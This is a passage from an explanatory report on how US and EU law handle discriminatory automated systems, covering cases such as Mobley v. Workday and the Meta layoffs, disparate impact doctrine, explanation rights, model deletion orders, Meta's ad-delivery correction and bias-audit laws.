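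The claimant must first identify a particular practice and show that it causes a gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for jobs, and the employer's software passes 300 white applicants and 200 Black applicants to a recruiter. The Black applicants' pass rate is two-thirds of the white applicants' rate, well below the 80% threshold that regulators use. If the employer also uses a written test, the claimant has to show whether the software or the test produced the gap, unless nobody can separate their effects.

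The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. For a scoring model, that would normally mean evidence that people with high scores do the job better. This step should worry employers, since Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers check whether its scores predict job performance.

Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt another practice that would have met its needs with a smaller gap. Lawyers call such a practice a less discriminatory alternative. In the example, it might be a second model that predicts performance equally well but passes 270 white and 230 Black applicants, a ratio of 85%. Such models may be easy to find, since different settings can produce many models of similar accuracy from the same data. But the claimant has the burden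 of proof at this step and can't search for such a model without the employer's data.

The two sides may also disagree about what the employer needs. For example, when Obermeyer and colleagues retrained a health program to predict illness, it selected more Black patients but was worse at finding expensive ones. Under a similar legal test, a hospital that wanted to help its sickest patients would have struggled to justify keeping the old model, while one that wanted to control costs could have argued that the new model didn't meet its needs.

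Age discrimination claims are harder to win. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer defend a practice by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court explained that an employer can meet this test even if it had a less discriminatory option.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that large companies use to manage recruitment. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI tools and that all of them rejected him. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026). His résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race. Mobley complained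 to the EEOC in June 2021. *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the agency dismissed the complaint in November 2022 and that he sued the following February.

He sued the vendor, Workday, although discrimination law mainly regulates employers. Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. She accepted that it could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly handed it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She also dismissed the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, which left the claim of disparate impact. These rulings did not establish what the software did, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the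 claimant's factual allegations are true.

In May 2025 Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the age claim. More than 15,000 people have joined. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is typically low, and that the court examines the evidence much more closely if the defendant later asks to break up the group.

Workday then argued that the federal age law doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. Lin disagreed in March 2026, HR Dive reports. In June she let claims under California law proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. The latest ruling listed in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reported on 6 July, denied Workday an immediate appeal on the age question.

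The plaintiffs have had less success in getting evidence. Workday had tested its software for bias, and they asked for the results. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge, Laurel Beeler, ruled that Workday could keep the results secret. Attorney-client privilege protected them because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and the tests were done to give legal advice. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that privilege can protect it too. Companies may be more willing to test if the results can't be used against them, but the people those tests concern may then never see the results.

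The plaintiffs also wanted records of the people who had applied to Workday's customers. Beeler ruled that Workday didn't control those records because it had no right to demand them from its customers. Some customers the plaintiffs subpoenaed had told them to ask Workday, and Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this themselves. She ordered Workday to hand over demographic reports it had compiled as an employer, since it uses the same tools on its own applicants.

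In September the plaintiffs asked to represent everyone affected by race, sex, age or disability discrimination. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and also asked Lin to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that the disputed features came from two different companies and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says that for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contains no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

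Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. But these results can't show whether the features made rejection more likely for older people, because most applications fail with or without AI. According to the plaintiffs' account of a Workday witness's testimony, the company's recruitment system handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or roughly one offer for every 13 applications.

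Interview rates could show discrimination. Suppose an employer interviewed 12% of younger applicants and 10% of older ones before switching on a feature, and 12% and 6% afterwards. If nothing else had changed, the feature would be the most likely cause of the drop. To make this comparison, the plaintiffs would need the applicants' ages, the outcome of each application and the date the employer switched the feature on, and these records are spread between Workday and its customers.

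Lin has scheduled a hearing on both requests for 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has found that Workday's software discriminates.

### The layoffs at Meta

Employees might seem better placed than applicants to prove discrimination, since they know the company and some of its systems. Twenty-six people whom Meta had selected for layoffs sued it on 13 July 2026. Meta was laying off nearly 8,000 employees, about 10% of its workforce.

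Employees suing Meta allege that it used several AI-assisted tools to rank staff, including a productivity score drawn from keystrokes, screen content, emails and browsing history. According to the complaint, quoted in Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*, many of the factors "by design, cannot be accumulated" by someone on medical or family leave. Meta denies this, and its spokesperson said in Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions* (2026) that "workforce management and organizational decisions were and are made by people, not AI."

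The alleged fault is ranking employees by total output without adjusting for medical leave. Suppose two engineers each complete ten tasks a month, but one takes three months of leave. Over a year, they complete 120 and 90 tasks, so the ranking puts the one who took leave well below the other, even though they work at the same speed. Dividing by months worked would fix this. The parties dispute whether Meta had such a ranking and whether anyone used it to choose whom to lay off.

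The workers asked Judge William Orrick for an emergency order to stop Meta from completing the layoffs, but he refused in mid-July. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he found "serious questions going to the merits" of their claims, but no proof yet of irreparable injury. Money could later make up for four of the five harms they listed, such as lost health insurance and shares. But the fifth was that four workers on visas sponsored by Meta might have to leave the country within 60 days, so he ordered Meta to explain how and why it had selected them.

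Orrick also said that the workers "were not in the rooms where it happened". Wiessner reports in *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you ...* that he felt bound to accept Meta's account at that stage because the workers had no evidence to contradict it. The workers' lawyers publicly asked current and former Meta staff to come forward with information.

*US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said the workers were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order and the record didn't persuade him they would probably succeed. He was assessing the evidence so far and did not find that Meta had treated them lawfully. He thought their claims were probably better suited to arbitration, a private process they had agreed to use for disputes with Meta.

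Like most American workers, they can't bring a class action or take their case to a jury because of their arbitration agreement. Arbitration is also confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for workers who isn't involved in the case, told Wiessner that someone who proved in arbitration that a system was discriminatory couldn't share the proof with colleagues. Companies say arbitration is faster and cheaper, which may be true for a dispute over one person's pay. But it works poorly for disparate impact claims, because each worker has to obtain and pay for the same statistical evidence separately.

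### Suing as a group

A single rejection is almost no evidence of disparate impact, which people can only detect by comparing outcomes for many applicants. Expert analysis is also expensive. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants and 50 lost jobs, each applicant's share of the loss was $2,000, far less than an expert would charge, but their combined loss of $2 million was enough to cover the fee.

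An American class action for money normally includes everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out, so people can receive compensation without having known that software rejected them. The age discrimination law instead uses a collective action, which people have to opt into, so the 15,000 people in Mobley's collective are only those who heard about the case and responded.

Critics argue that group claims treat different decisions as one. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let a few women sue on behalf of about 1.5 million female employees, mainly because local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion and nothing tied those decisions together. Workday makes a similar argument about its customers' recruiters. A company that faces millions of claimants may also settle a weak case rather than risk losing it. Members of the group depend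 on lawyers they didn't choose. In January 2026, Lin questioned whether Mobley's lawyers could handle a class, saying that evidence indicated they had been "asleep at the wheel".

Shared software could supply the connection that was missing at Wal-Mart. When Lin approved the age group, she reasoned that Workday's sorting and ranking amounted to a unified policy. But evidence from pymetrics, the vendor of game-based hiring tests, partly supports both sides. Its models met the 80% guideline for Black applicants overall, but not in every position. Claimants who had to use the overall figure would probably have lost, while those rejected for the positions furthest below the guideline had a strong case. Because each job had its own model, a court would have had to examine the models separately.

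A court can also decide the questions separately. It could rule for all claimants at once on whether a particular feature ranks older applicants lower, and determine later who would have been hired otherwise. The second question would be no easier, but each claimant would no longer have to prove how the software works.

### Federal policy since April 2025

The EEOC once supported Mobley by opposing Workday's attempt to have the case dismissed and citing its guidance on software used to select workers, which it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows.

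The order argues that the disparate impact doctrine comes close to presuming discrimination wherever groups have different results. It says employers who fear lawsuits will then consider race to balance their numbers, which the administration regards as discrimination in itself and a threat to selection on merit. Civil rights groups reply that a gap alone has never been enough for an employer to lose a case, because employers can defend any practice the job requires. They also argue that intent is almost impossible to prove when a program makes the selection, so without the doctrine the law would miss most algorithmic bias.

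The administration is right that an employer worried about its figures might be tempted to quietly lower its standards for one group, and the three-step test doesn't prevent this. But Title VII already forbids it directly, and Obermeyer and colleagues narrowed a racial gap by predicting illness better, without racial balancing. Ending disparate impact enforcement would remove a reason to look for such improvements.

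The EEOC told its staff to close remaining disparate impact complaints by the end of September 2025. In December the Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. The CFPB's lending rule and the FTC's policy change followed in 2026.

But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Congress wrote the three steps into Title VII in 1991, so workers and applicants can still sue under it after the EEOC closes their complaints. Mobley's case has continued without the agency's help. Dayton's BIN 1340 reports that his lawyers asked to proceed as a class action 17 months after the order. In February 2026, the charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, asked the court to uphold disparate impact claims about age.

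People harmed by schools or welfare offices that receive federal money have fewer options. The Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals can't sue under the federal disparate impact rules that cover these organisations. Only the government can enforce those rules, so people lose their protection when an agency repeals its rules or stops applying them.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and since October Connecticut employers have been unable to defend a decision on the grounds that a tool made it (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). California's disparate impact rules have explicitly covered automated systems since October 2025. Lin's June ruling could make California law useful well beyond the state, because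 a vendor based there may have to answer for its conduct there even when the applicant lives and applies elsewhere (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*).

### When a correction is itself discrimination

An employer that wants to correct a biased model before anyone sues could set a separate threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues proposed, but this is the method most likely to be illegal in American hiring. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-off scores because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lenders face a general ban on treating applicants differently by race or sex. In the earlier lending example, the lender reached equalized odds by refusing some members of group A regardless of their finances. If group A were a racial group, each of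 those people would have a simple disparate treatment claim.

Age is an exception. The Supreme Court held in *General Dynamics v. Cline* (2004) that federal law doesn't stop employers from favouring older workers over younger ones, so an employer might lawfully set a lower threshold for applicants over 40 if state law allows it.

The leading case on corrections more generally is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters written and oral exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed. Under the city's rules, none of the 15 vacancies could have gone to a Black candidate. The city feared a disparate impact claim and threw out the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4.

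The majority held that the city had rejected the results because of race, which is disparate treatment. An employer may do that only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. As well as a statistical gap, the employer would need evidence that the test wasn't related to the job, or that the employer had refused an equally good and less discriminatory alternative.

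Joshua Kroll and six colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that correcting an algorithm's results afterwards could meet the same objection, so designers should build in fairness from the start. If they are right, the law favours preventing bias over correcting it later. The legal scholar Pauline Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* concerned identifiable people who had studied for an exam, passed it and then lost their chance of promotion because of race. She argued that an employer that changes a model for future applicants takes nothing from anyone, since nobody is entitled to be assessed with a flawed model. The *Ricci* majority similarly accepted that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

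Kim's distinction seems right, and it also covers most corrections to a system already in use. An employer that replaces its model in June doesn't change the decisions it made in May, and June's applicants have no results to lose. But the distinction protects only the act of changing the model. If the new version treats applicants differently by race, each of its decisions can still be challenged, so it matters whether information about groups is used to revise the model or to judge individual applicants.

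| Correction | Does the system use the applicant's group? | Position in American hiring law |
|---|---|---|
| Separate thresholds by race or sex | Yes, for every decision | Forbidden |
| Reweighting the training data by group | No, only during training | Largely untested |
| Editing a language model's activations | No, only to find the direction to remove | Largely untested |
| Choosing the model with the smaller gap | No, only when comparing models | Probably lawful |
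| Predicting a better target | No | Lawful |

The Supreme Court's 2023 decision on university admissions makes the middle rows less certain, because a challenger could argue that any step taken for a racial purpose is suspect.

Remedying past harm is closer to the facts of *Ricci*. An employer that reran old applications and took jobs away from people it had already hired would repeat New Haven's mistake. Offering the next vacancies to everyone the faulty model wrongly rejected, whatever their race, would be much safer. The Dutch student finance agency did something comparable when it repaid every penalised student without asking about anyone's background.

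The strong-basis test also gives companies a reason to avoid race-conscious corrections. To justify one, a company needs evidence that it was probably breaking the law, and claimants would want to see that evidence. Workday's testing stayed private because lawyers ran it, but a company that relied on such tests in court to defend a correction would probably have to disclose them.

### Europe's shifted burden of proof

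Under the EU's equality directives, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none. In most member states, this rule has applied since 2003 to discrimination based on race, and to discrimination at work based on religion, disability, age or sexual orientation. Sex discrimination law had a similar rule earlier.

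In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, the European Court of Justice considered a Danish employer whose staff couldn't tell how it calculated their individual pay supplements. The court ruled that if women earned less on average and the system totally lacked transparency, the employer had to prove that it didn't discriminate. The same reasoning would suit a secret scoring model.

But a claimant still needs those average figures. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer in her forties, twice applied for the same kind of job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview. She asked to see the file of the person it had hired. The court ruled in 2012 that she had no right to it, although a refusal to give any information could count as one of the facts that suggest discrimination. This gives claimants some help when an employer discloses nothing, but an employer may be able to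 avoid that inference of discrimination by disclosing a little.

A Dutch case shows what shifting the burden of proof can achieve. A Black student at VU Amsterdam complained that exam-monitoring software had trouble detecting her face, so she had to sit with a lamp shining on it. In December 2022 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found her account, together with research on face detection and darker skin, enough to presume discrimination. The university then had to produce evidence from the software's records. In October 2023 the institute accepted that this evidence rebutted the presumption, so she lost her main claim, though it criticised how the university had handled her complaint. Mobley's lawyers have spent years trying to reach the stage where the side with the records has to use them.

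EU law forbids racial discrimination at work and in services such as loans and housing, and largely does the same for sex. For age, disability, religion and sexual orientation, EU directives cover only work and training. If a lender's model gives an elderly borrower a lower score because of age, the borrower has to rely on national law.

European law also limits how a biased system can be corrected. Setting a different threshold for each ethnic group would normally be direct discrimination, which an employer can rarely justify. Countries may allow positive action to offset disadvantages, but the Court of Justice has rejected rules that automatically prefer women with equal qualifications. It accepted one that left room to consider each man's case. An automatic bonus in a scoring program looks more like the rules it rejected.

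### Rights to an explanation and to human review

Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, has restricted decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. An organisation may make these decisions only if a contract requires them, a law permits them or the person explicitly consents. If the decision is based on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

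The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a lender can have an employee approve each automated decision. The Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it when deciding whom to accept. The company that calculates the score can therefore no longer avoid responsibility simply by saying that its customers decide.

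People can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. In February 2025 the court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It said a company must explain in an understandable way which personal data it used and how. A complex formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to say how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must see the information and decide what to disclose.

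The AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions a person makes with the help of certain high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit and welfare. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. As adopted in 2024, the Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for this right. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules for these uses to December 2027 at the latest. The postponement would include the article that defines high-risk systems but not the right to an explanation, which would have little effect without that definition.

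Explanations help people correct errors in their own data more than they help them prove discrimination. If a Dutch student had learned that living close to her parents had raised her risk score, she could have shown that she really did live away from home. To prove discrimination, she would also have needed to know how that rule affected students with a migration background, which an explanation of her own score wouldn't have included. Human review has a similar limit because the reviewer sees one case at a time, and the reviewer may also simply trust the score.

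### Liability for the damage

The European Commission tried to make proof easier with its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken certain duties, and a link between that breach and the system's output was reasonably likely, the court would have presumed the link. Supporters thought victims of opaque systems would otherwise have no realistic claim, while opponents thought the proposal added complexity on top of the AI Act. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it.

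The new Product Liability Directive, which did become law, treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It includes disclosure orders and presumptions much like those in the abandoned proposal, but it compensates only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. According to its preamble, discrimination doesn't by itself trigger liability, so a rejected job applicant can't use the directive to claim lost wages. A patient whose illness worsened because a defective program ranked her too low might be able to claim under it, because she was injured. Other victims can still bring claims under equality law, or seek compensation for distress under the GDPR if the organisation broke data protection rules.

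Group claims are also unevenly available in Europe. Since June 2023, approved organisations have been able to sue on behalf of consumers under certain EU laws, including the GDPR. This helps people refused loans more than job applicants, who aren't acting as consumers.

Some discrimination claims can be brought without an identifiable victim. In 2008 the Court of Justice considered the case of Feryn, a Belgian company whose director had said publicly that it wouldn't hire immigrants to install its doors. Belgium's equality body sued even though nobody had come forward to say the company had rejected them. The court held that the statement was direct discrimination and that countries may allow such cases without an identifiable complainant. Two EU directives gave member states until June 2026 to let equality bodies act in court. An equality body could in principle sue over a job advertisement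 that a platform shows mainly to men, on behalf of women who never learned that the job existed. It would still need the platform's data, or its own paired test advertisements like those that Imana and colleagues bought.

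## What regulators can order after a biased system is found

An equality body that sued over a job advertisement shown mainly to men couldn't win compensation for unknown women, but a court could order the platform to change how it delivers advertisements. Regulators have ordered companies to delete a model or correct it under supervision, and some laws now require organisations to look for bias before anyone complains. These measures mostly repair the system, and few of them help the people it has already harmed.

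### Deleting the model

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, developed the model deletion order in cases about misused data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to destroy the data and any algorithms built on it. In 2021 it gave a similar order to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop facial recognition software. The following year, the weight-loss company WW agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission. If WW had deleted only the data, it would have kept whatever the algorithms had learned from it. Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up profits made by breaking the law.

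Unlike those cases, the FTC's case against Rite Aid was about bias. Between 2012 and 2020, this American pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. The software alerted staff when it matched a customer's face to a picture in the database. The FTC alleged in December 2023 that thousands of these alerts were about the wrong person, and that they had led staff to follow, search and publicly accuse customers, including an 11-year-old girl. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) reviews 15 American legal actions, including this one, and notes the allegation that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had only tested the technology in a limited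 number of stores.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the customers' images and any models derived from them, and tell third parties that had received the images to do the same. If it used a similar system after the ban, it would have to test the system's accuracy, tell customers when it added them to a database or acted on a match, and answer complaints in writing.

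The order ended the system's use and dealt with some of the copies, but it gave no money to the customers staff had searched or thrown out. The FTC has had less power to recover money for consumers since 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled against it in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. Rite Aid was bankrupt when it settled, and it closed its last stores in 2025.

Deletion makes the most sense when a company should never have had the data, or when nobody needs the system. It makes less sense for a system like the health program that underestimated how sick Black patients were. Without the program, hospitals would have relied on doctors, whose choices had done little to narrow the gap.

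Deleting a biased lending model doesn't reverse its refusals or remove its effects from credit files and staff habits. A regulator's order can also cover models derived from it, but someone has to find them, and the lender may not know about a model that a customer trained on its scores.

Deletion can also destroy evidence. A woman wrongly accused by Rite Aid's staff might need the picture that the software matched to her face as proof of how poor the match was. FTC orders have typically let companies keep material they need for pending litigation, which protects people who have already sued but not those who haven't yet learned what happened to them. A regulator could instead order the company to stop using the model and leave a sealed copy with an independent custodian until the deadline for claims has passed.

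### Meta's supervised correction

The best-documented order to correct a system is the 2022 settlement over Meta's housing advertisements. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Meta's delivery algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act. Without admitting liability, Meta agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System and to stop using a tool that helped housing advertisers find particular audiences. It also paid a $115,054 penalty, the legal maximum at the time, according to the department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc*.

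The correction works through the auctions that decide which advertisement a user sees. As Imana and colleagues explain, Meta gives each competing advertisement a total value:

total value = bid × estimated chance that the user will act + quality score

The action Meta predicts is usually a click. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 10 and a quality score of 0.1, and Meta estimates that one man has a 4% chance of clicking on it and one woman a 2% chance. The advertisement's value is its bid times the chance of a click, plus its quality score, which comes to 0.5 in his auction and 0.3 in hers. If the best rival advertisement is worth 0.35 in both, he sees the housing advertisement and she doesn't. Multiplying the bid by 1.5 in her auction raises the value to 0.4, so she sees it too. Halving the bid in his auction instead lowers the value to 0.3, so neither of them sees it. Meta could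 therefore balance the audience by only lowering bids for men, without showing the advertisement to any more women.

The program that adjusts the bids doesn't receive the user's race or sex. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of the advertisement's audience to predict whether a higher or lower bid would bring the audience closer to the target mix. Meta calculates that mix from everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has recently seen any advertisement on its platforms, giving more weight to people who saw more advertisements. If women account for 50% of the views in that group but only 40% of the housing advertisement's views, 10% of its views would have to move from men to women, a figure called the variance in the settlement.

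The targets rose in stages during 2023. By April, 72.2% of housing advertisements with more than 1,000 views had to have a racial variance of 10% or less, and by December the share had to reach 81%. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. The table gives the final targets for these advertisements and the results for May to August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

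| Variance | Share of advertisements required | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, including those for smaller advertisements, but about one larger advertisement in seven still had a racial variance above 10%. The reviewer, Guidehouse, produced figures that matched Meta's exactly, but this is weak confirmation because it calculated them from totals Meta supplied. Meta had also proposed and paid Guidehouse, though the Justice Department had to agree to the choice. Guidehouse did test Meta's method on invented data. It found that the results were sensitive to how confident Meta had to be before assigning a user to a racial group, but considered Meta's 50% cut-off reasonable.

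The independent test by Imana and colleagues is better evidence that the order changed the system, though the targets didn't measure the lost reach or the added cost. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for small and large campaigns, so that a company can't leave its largest campaigns uncorrected. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, Ebadolahi (2025) also recommends counting the people reached instead of views, ruling out levelling down and giving independent auditors the data they need.

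A January 2023 letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set 27 June 2026 as the settlement's end date. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or submit to Guidehouse's checks. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but Meta could let the correction for housing advertisements weaken to the level of the correction for job and credit advertisements, which never had binding targets.

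The penalty went to the government, and people who had missed housing advertisements received nothing.

### New York City's audits

The Justice Department had to investigate Meta before it could demand anything, but New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools checked for bias. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates for a job in the city has had to get an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and race. The employer must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

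The law doesn't require the employer to correct anything. If a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 15% of Black applicants, the employer can publish the ratio of 50% and keep using the tool. Publishing the ratio would give rejected applicants useful evidence for a discrimination claim, so employers have a reason not to publish it.

Few employers seem to have published the bias audits required by New York City's Local Law 144. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues describe how student investigators checked 391 employers' websites and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't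 distinguish an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency had mainly waited for complaints and had received two in two years. Candidates who don't know about a tool are unlikely to complain that its audit is missing.

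### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, but in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect, the governor signed a law replacing it (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law does not impose a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

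The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, focuses on informing people. An organisation must tell them that it uses an automated tool to help make decisions about things such as jobs, loans, homes or public benefits. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the tool's role and explain how to request more information, including the tool's name, version and developer. The person can correct factual errors, but not a score or prediction. They can also ask for a human review, which the organisation must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

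Under these rules, Derek Mobley could have learned which employers had used a tool to reject him and who made it, but not how it treated younger applicants. The law also voids contracts in which a vendor or its customer passes on liability for its own discrimination, so a vendor can't avoid responsibility by making employers promise to cover its losses.

Colorado's law exempts advertising, so it would not apply to Meta's delivery system. An exemption for fraud prevention may also exclude models like the one used by the Dutch tax office. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, enough for less than half a full-time post. People can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws.

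### The EU's duty to correct

The EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit, to examine their training data for bias and keep monitoring the systems after selling them. If a company has reason to think a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it and tell its customers. National authorities can order these steps and take the system off the market if the company doesn't comply.

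But these duties don't apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Authorities got their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 as planned, according to Data Protection Report (2026), though some countries still had to set theirs up. So for 16 months, an authority can have the power to enforce the Act but be unable to use it to get a biased hiring tool corrected, because the duty to correct it doesn't apply yet.

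As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act exempts most high-risk systems already on the market before its requirements take effect, unless their design changes significantly. It gives systems meant for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. A vendor might therefore leave an old tool unchanged to avoid the new duties, even if the tool needs improving.

The July amendment may help with missing group labels. It gives organisations wider legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

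| | New York City | Colorado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the duties apply | Since July 2023 | From January 2027 | From December 2027 for most high-risk systems |
| Must the organisation look for bias? | Yes, once a year | No | Yes |
| Must it correct the system? | No | No | Yes |
| Must it tell people when it finds bias? | No, but it must publish audit results | No | No |
| Must it compensate them? | No | No | No |

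A vendor that corrects a hiring tool under the EU AI Act will have to tell the employers that use it, but neither the vendor nor the employers will have to contact the applicants the tool wrongly rejected.

Governments also use public registers and impact assessments, but there is little evidence that either leads to corrections. Amsterdam's welfare model, for example, passed its reviews before failing its pilot. Investigators struggle without registers, which would at least tell an equality body which agency to ask. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, reports that equality bodies often can't find out which systems public agencies use. French campaigners who asked for details of a risk score for family benefits received the code of old versions and a partly blacked-out list of variables.

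### Logs that can trace victims

Many proposals for redress start with better records. For each decision, a useful log would record the data the system received, the score it gave, the version and threshold in use, the staff member's decision and who received the result. An auditor could then rerun old cases through a corrected model to find the people harmed.

With logs, American hospitals would have avoided much of the search for old kidney tests, and the Dutch student finance agency would have known whom it had visited in its early trials. Logs could also establish which applicants Workday's AI scored.

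Storing the records would cost little. If each record takes 10 kilobytes, a million decisions fit into 10 gigabytes, less than many phones hold. Security and legal work would cost more. Privacy is the more serious objection, because a log of failed applications and fraud scores could do great harm if hackers stole it or another agency used it to judge people again. A law could restrict the log to audits and claims and set a date for deleting it. A national statistics office could hold the group labels separately, as Statistics Netherlands did.

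How long organisations must keep records matters a great deal. The EU AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, while Colorado will require three years of compliance records. In Michigan, the deadline for claims came eight to ten years after the false fraud accusations. Keeping logs for six months would protect people only if someone found the bias almost immediately. Colorado's records may cover little more than software versions and changes, in which case they would show when a tool changed but not whom it rejected.

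### Notice when an organisation finds bias

A log doesn't help people who never learn that they are in it. A regulator could require an organisation that finds bias to write to everyone the system may have harmed, much as companies in Europe and the United States must often notify people after a data breach. The letter would say when the organisation used the system, what went wrong and how to make a claim. People who never suspected that a machine had rejected them could then act before the deadline.

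If 1,000 people receive a letter because a biased tool caused 50 of them to lose a job, 950 will worry about a loss they didn't suffer. That seems acceptable. At $2 each, the letters would cost $2,000, while the 50 people in the earlier example lost $2 million in total.

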